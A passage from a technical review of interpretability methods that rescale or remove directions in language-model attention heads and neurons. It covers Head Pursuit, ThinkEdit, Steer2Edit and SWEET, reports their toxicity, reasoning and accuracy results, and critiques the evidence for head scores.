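| Engineered prompts | 32 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.95 |

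The heads chosen by average logit produced most of the reduction in five of the six rows, and slightly more than Head Pursuit in one of those five. A classifier judged toxicity in these tests. As a second check, Basile and colleagues counted offensive words that weren't on the list they had used to select heads. With 32 heads inverted, the count fell to 72% and 56% of its original level on the two sets, so the effect wasn't limited to the listed words.

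For image classification, the gap between the two rankings depended on the task. In LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a model that takes images and text, inverting 32 heads cut accuracy on handwritten digits to 12% of its original level when the heads were selected by Head Pursuit and 14% when they were selected by average logit. Inverting random heads left it at 99%. On a dataset of textures, accuracy was 58% of its original level with Head Pursuit and 96% with random heads, while inverting the heads selected by average logit did not reduce accuracy (102%).

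### Do inversion and amplification mirror each other?

The captioning experiments change the same heads in both directions, so they offer a rough test of linearity. Basile and colleagues asked LLaVA-NeXT-7B to caption photographs while they inverted heads or multiplied their outputs by 5. These gains move the stream by −2 and +4 times the head output. If the number of concept words responded linearly, amplification would raise it by twice as much as inversion lowers it. The table gives the counts for 16 heads as multiples of the original count:

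| Concept | After inversion | After a gain of 5 | Linear estimate for a gain of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 0.18 | 1.39 | 2.64 |
| Sentiments | 0.10 | 4.97 | 2.80 |
| Quantity | 0.10 | 1.50 | 2.80 |

The response is far from linear in all three cases, and the errors go in both directions. The table shows that the effect of inverting the heads poorly predicts how much amplifying them will change the text. It can't show how much of the error comes from normalisation, later layers or the step from logits to words, because the table reports word counts, not logits. A word count can't fall below zero, and one early word can change the rest of a caption.

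Both interventions had the effect Basile and colleagues intended, and CIDEr, a score for how well a caption matches human descriptions, stayed above 80% of its original value for all three concepts. Inverting 16 random heads left the counts near or above their original level. Using more heads didn't always strengthen the effect. Amplifying 8 colour heads gave a count of 1.53, while 16 gave 1.39 and 32 gave 2.44.

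Basile and colleagues also varied the gain on 32 colour heads from 2 to 8. As the gain increased, the number of colour words rose smoothly and caption quality fell gradually, by up to 12% at gains of 5 or less. This is a dose-response curve, but it contains no gains between 0 and 2, so it doesn't give the slope at a gain of 1. The experiment also scaled the heads as a group, so it can't show whether heads with higher scores respond more strongly.

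A control should measure the quality of the text as well as the number of colour words, as a result from another model, Gemma3-12B, shows. Inverting 32 random heads reduced the number of colour words to 0.27 of its original level, while inverting the 32 selected heads left it at 1.06. However, CIDEr also fell to 0.25 with the random heads, so the captions lost their colours because they had stopped describing the pictures.

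### A separate gain for each part of a head

A head's output can mix useful and useless information, and scaling the whole output by one gain can't separate them. *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2024) gave different parts of a head's output different weights, in models such as CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing its vector with the vectors of text descriptions.

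They first found the principal components of each head's outputs, the perpendicular directions along which the outputs vary most. If $v_k$ are these directions and $g_k$ the weights, the new output is, in simplified form,

$$o' = \sum_k g_k\,(o\cdot v_k)\,v_k.$$

This is the component edit with many directions instead of one. Setting all the weights equal gives back whole-head rescaling.

On ImageNet photographs, a head's first principal component explained about half of its variance in early layers, but only about a tenth in late layers. For some heads, a description of this component alone matched a description of the whole head almost exactly. The roles of other heads were spread over several components, so keeping or removing a single direction would probably miss much of what they do.

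Basile and colleagues tested the method on 70 combinations of seven models and ten datasets. They report that it is about as accurate as fine-tuning the whole model but trains up to 10,000 times fewer parameters. Even a single linear map applied to the model's output requires about 100 times as many parameters as their method.

The result supports the idea that heads already contain most of the information needed for these tasks. It provides little evidence about projection scores, because training sets the gains. A component with a small projection onto the right answer could receive a large gain if that improves classification, and the method would still work.

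### Removing a direction from a few heads

Editing components along a behavioural direction relies more directly on the projection score. *ThinkEdit* (Sun, Yan and Weng, 2025) used such an edit to fix a problem in models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 sometimes reasoned very briefly, and those answers were less accurate than average.

To find a direction for short reasoning, Sun and colleagues collected responses to 1,000 school maths problems. At each layer, they took the average residual stream for responses with under 100 tokens of reasoning and subtracted the average for those with over 1,000. They scaled each layer's direction to length 1, then scored each head in that layer by projecting the head's average output on the short responses onto this direction.

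They then took the top 2% of heads and removed the component along the direction, using the matrix edit above with a gain of 0. This changed 0.1% of each model's parameters. The table gives accuracy before and after, in per cent, averaged over ten runs:

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU elementary maths | MATH level 1 | MATH level 5 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 14B | 90.8 → 93.5 | 95.1 → 96.5 | 96.3 → 96.5 | 90.3 → 91.2 | 91.5 → 91.8 |
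| Llama, 8B | 82.3 → 89.0 | 96.0 → 96.1 | 93.5 → 94.1 | 85.5 → 85.9 | 87.3 → 87.6 |
| Qwen, 1.5B | 79.2 → 83.3 | 68.5 → 86.2 | 93.0 → 93.9 | 75.5 → 74.9 | 82.2 → 82.7 |

Accuracy rose in 14 of the 15 cases, by 2.4 percentage points on average. The largest improvement was for the smallest model on MMLU, and without it the average is 1.3 points. Sun and colleagues found that this model had sometimes given its answer directly instead of using the multiple-choice format, and that the edited model followed the format more reliably. So this improvement may have little to do with the length of the reasoning.

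The edit came closer to its purpose on the shortest responses. For the 8B model on the hardest problems, the shortest 5% of responses grew from 618 to 791 tokens on average, and their accuracy rose from 79% to 96%. The shortest responses before and after the edit may answer different problems, though, so a shift in which problems get short answers could explain part of the rise. Average length over all responses rose by only about 3.5% in the two larger models and fell by 6.7% in the smallest.

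Sun and colleagues varied the strength of the direction in the whole residual stream rather than in the selected heads. Adding the direction shortened the reasoning in all three models, and subtracting it lengthened the reasoning. This is good evidence that the direction controls length, but it doesn't test the heads, because the added vector is the same whatever they output. They also compared the edited models only with the originals, so removing the direction from a random 2% of heads might help too.

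### Setting the strength from the score

ThinkEdit treats every selected head alike. A successor from the same group, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, gives each head and MLP neuron its own strength, which depends on its score. The score *c* is the cosine between the component's average output and the direction. The strength is

$$\lambda = \operatorname{sign}(c)\,\frac{\max(|c|-\rho\alpha,\;0)}{\rho(1-\alpha)},$$

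where ρ sets how cautious the edit is overall and α how many components it leaves alone. With ρ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, a head with a cosine of 0.3 gets a strength of (0.3 − 0.05)/0.45, or about 0.56. A head with a cosine of −0.3 gets −0.56, and one with a cosine of 0.05 or less in either direction gets no edit.

The edit adds $\lambda\, d\,k^{\top}$ to the output matrix, where *k* is $W^{\top}d$ scaled to length 1. Substituting this into the earlier formula shows that it is a component edit with a gain of

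$$g = 1 + \frac{\lambda}{\lVert W^{\top}d\rVert}.$$

Heads that support the behaviour get a gain above 1, and heads that oppose it get a gain below 1. Two heads with the same strength can get very different gains. A strength of 0.56 gives a gain of 1.28 when $\lVert W^{\top}d\rVert$ is 2, but a gain of 2.11 when $\lVert W^{\top}d\rVert$ is 0.5. The edit amplifies a head more, relative to what it already writes, when its output matrix can write only weakly along *d*.

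Sun and colleagues used the method to make Llama-2-7B-Chat refuse more harmful requests disguised by jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The refusal rate rose from 50% to 88%, while average accuracy on three unrelated benchmarks fell from 35.5% to 28.0%. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the share of questions on which the model preferred a true answer to a plausible false one rose from 40% to 53%, while accuracy elsewhere fell from 65.8% to 62.7%. In both cases, most edits were to a small number of attention heads.

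Shortening a model's reasoning required editing many neurons instead. For Qwen3-4B-Thinking, editing heads made so little difference that the final version didn't edit them. ThinkEdit changed the length of the shortest responses by editing only heads. The results are compatible, since ThinkEdit used other models and had little effect on average length, but they are a reason not to assume that heads control reasoning length in general.

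In one *Steer2Edit* test, Sun and colleagues replaced the cosine with an ordinary projection score, the dot product of the average output and the scaled direction. The edited models mostly broke. Qwen3-4B-Thinking wrote only 21 tokens of reasoning on average, and its accuracy fell to 0.13%. They explain that output vectors vary greatly in length between layers, so layers with long vectors dominate the edit.

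The raw score may still rank heads well, because the damage in the test may come from edits that were too strong. The test kept the rest of the method unchanged, including a strength formula designed for scores between −1 and 1. A raw projection of 10 would give a strength of about 22, compared with at most 2.1 for a cosine. ThinkEdit ranked heads by a raw projection, applied the same gain to all of them, and improved accuracy.

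In a more direct test of whether the size of a score matters, Sun and colleagues replaced the graded rule with a hard cut-off that edits the same number of components. Averaged over six models, the measure of the intended behaviour fell from 0.79 to 0.61 and accuracy on other tasks fell from 0.54 to 0.45, both on a scale from 0 to 1. This suggests that it helps to edit components with larger scores more strongly. But a difference in the total strength of the edits could also explain the gap, and in one of the two reasoning models the cut-off did just as well.

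### Removing a direction from most heads

Fu, Zhao and colleagues returned to full removal in *SWEET* (2026), but applied it to many more heads. They wanted to stop reasoning models from being misled by irrelevant information, such as an extra sentence in a maths problem that doesn't affect the answer. For each model, they found 20 problems that it solved only without the extra sentence, and compared its activations on the two versions.

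They computed one direction for heads and another for MLP neurons. The head direction was the difference between the average streams over the two complete responses. The neuron direction was the difference between the streams at the points where the extra sentence most changed the next-token prediction. Both directions gave less weight to dimensions in which the difference varied a lot between problems. They then removed the component along the head direction from every head with a positive projection score, and the component along the neuron direction from the top 25% of positively scored neurons.

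In Qwen3-4B, 824 heads had positive scores, roughly 70% of the total. When so many heads change at once, interactions between them could make the sum of the predictions for each head badly wrong.

The direction for heads is also hard to interpret. When Fu and colleagues listed the tokens whose unembedding vectors align best with it, they mostly got fragments such as "icorn" and "idebar". The direction was fairly stable across different sets of response pairs, though. In four of the five models, directions computed from 20 pairs had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.94 with a direction computed from separate pairs, and in the fifth the cosine similarity was 0.86.

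They compared all three editing methods on five maths benchmarks. To make the comparison fair, they gave ThinkEdit and Steer2Edit directions from problems with and without the extra sentence and tuned both methods for this task, which led to ThinkEdit editing 5% of heads instead of 2%. The models are versions of Qwen (32B) and Llama (8B) distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and the figures are average accuracy in per cent:

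| Method | 32B, original problems | 32B, with irrelevant sentence | 8B, original problems | 8B, with irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 75.4 | 66.4 | 60.0 | 46.1 |
| ThinkEdit | 73.6 | 66.4 | 63.8 | 53.6 |
| Steer2Edit | 76.9 | 71.0 | 65.4 | 56.4 |
| SWEET, heads only | 76.4 | 72.6 | 65.6 | 55.6 |
| SWEET, heads and neurons | 78.1 | 75.7 | 63.3 | 61.5 |

Averaged over all five models, the full version of SWEET raised accuracy on problems with irrelevant sentences from 53.7% to 65.5%, and no other editing or steering method in the comparison got above 60.1%. But much of this lead comes from SWEET's edits to neurons. When it edited only heads, SWEET was 1.6 points ahead of Steer2Edit in the larger model and 0.8 points behind in the smaller one, although Steer2Edit also edited neurons. So the comparison doesn't settle whether it is better to remove a component from many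 heads or to adjust each head by a different amount.

Fu and colleagues chose the number of heads by trying several on 100 calibration problems, each with and without an irrelevant sentence. These are the average accuracies over both versions:

| Share of positively scored heads edited | Five models | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 74.7% | 81.5% |
| 1% | 76.1% | 86.5% |
| 2% | 76.1% | 83.5% |
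| 5% | 78.8% | 91.0% |
| 10% | 80.2% | 90.0% |
| 25% | 81.5% | 89.5% |
| 100% | 81.5% | 86.0% |

On average, accuracy improved as the component was removed from more heads, up to 25% of them, and then levelled off, roughly as expected if the highest-scoring heads matter most. In Qwen3-4B, accuracy peaked at 41 heads, and removing the component from the other 783 as well lowered it by 5 points. Judging by the scores alone, editing each further head should have helped a little. With only 100 problems, differences of a few points could be due to chance, but the 5-point fall is at least a warning that weakly scored heads may also contribute something useful along the direction.

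ThinkEdit's calibration offers some evidence that the sign of the score matters too. Removing the component from all heads, including those that write against the direction, cut average accuracy from 77.3% to 64.7%. SWEET edited only positively scored heads and did much better. But the sign can't fully explain the difference, because ThinkEdit was already slightly less accurate than the unedited models when it edited the top 25% of heads, nearly all of which should have had positive scores, at least in Qwen3-4B. The two methods probably differ in some other way, such as exactly how they compute the direction.

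### Good selections and accurate scores

All these edits changed behaviour in the intended direction, but they could have done so even if the scores were inaccurate. Suppose three heads have scores of 3, 2 and 1, and editing them separately would improve the output by 0.2, −0.1 and 1.5. If the heads don't interact, editing all three improves it by 1.6. The experiment succeeds even though the scores predict an improvement of 6, the lowest-scoring head produces nearly all of the actual improvement, and editing the second head makes the output slightly worse. As with the LOCOS ablations, success is evidence only for the selected heads as a group.

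Tuning also makes it easier for these edits to succeed. Steer2Edit runs a coarse search over 125 combinations of its three settings, then a finer search, and keeps the combination that best produces the desired behaviour on separate data. SWEET chooses how many heads and neurons to edit by measuring accuracy. An edit can therefore succeed even if the scores don't predict how large it should be. If all the scores were ten times too large, a different setting could compensate.

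A random-head control shows at least whether the ranking is better than chance. *Head Pursuit* includes one in every experiment, and its selected heads usually had far more effect on the target than random heads from the same layers. ThinkEdit has no such control, and the main comparisons for Steer2Edit and SWEET are with other methods. Useful controls for component edits would be to remove the same direction from random heads, which tests the choice of heads, and to remove a random direction from the selected heads, which tests the choice of direction.

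*Head Pursuit* also varies the gain on a fixed set of heads, whereas SWEET keeps the gain at 0 and varies the number of heads. Sun and colleagues vary ρ, the overall strength of Steer2Edit's head edits, with neuron edits switched off. They find that refusals can rise substantially with a moderate loss in other abilities. But ρ also affects the threshold for editing a head, so changing it alters both how many heads they edit and how much they change each one.

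To test whether scores predict effect sizes, a researcher would have to rescale heads one at a time, at gains *g* such as 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 2, and plot the change in a logit difference against (*g* − 1) times each head's score. Rescaling each head's whole output, and then only its component along the direction, would show how much of the prediction error comes from the rest of the output. In a model with 1,024 heads, the two versions would take about 8,000 runs per prompt, which is feasible for short prompts.
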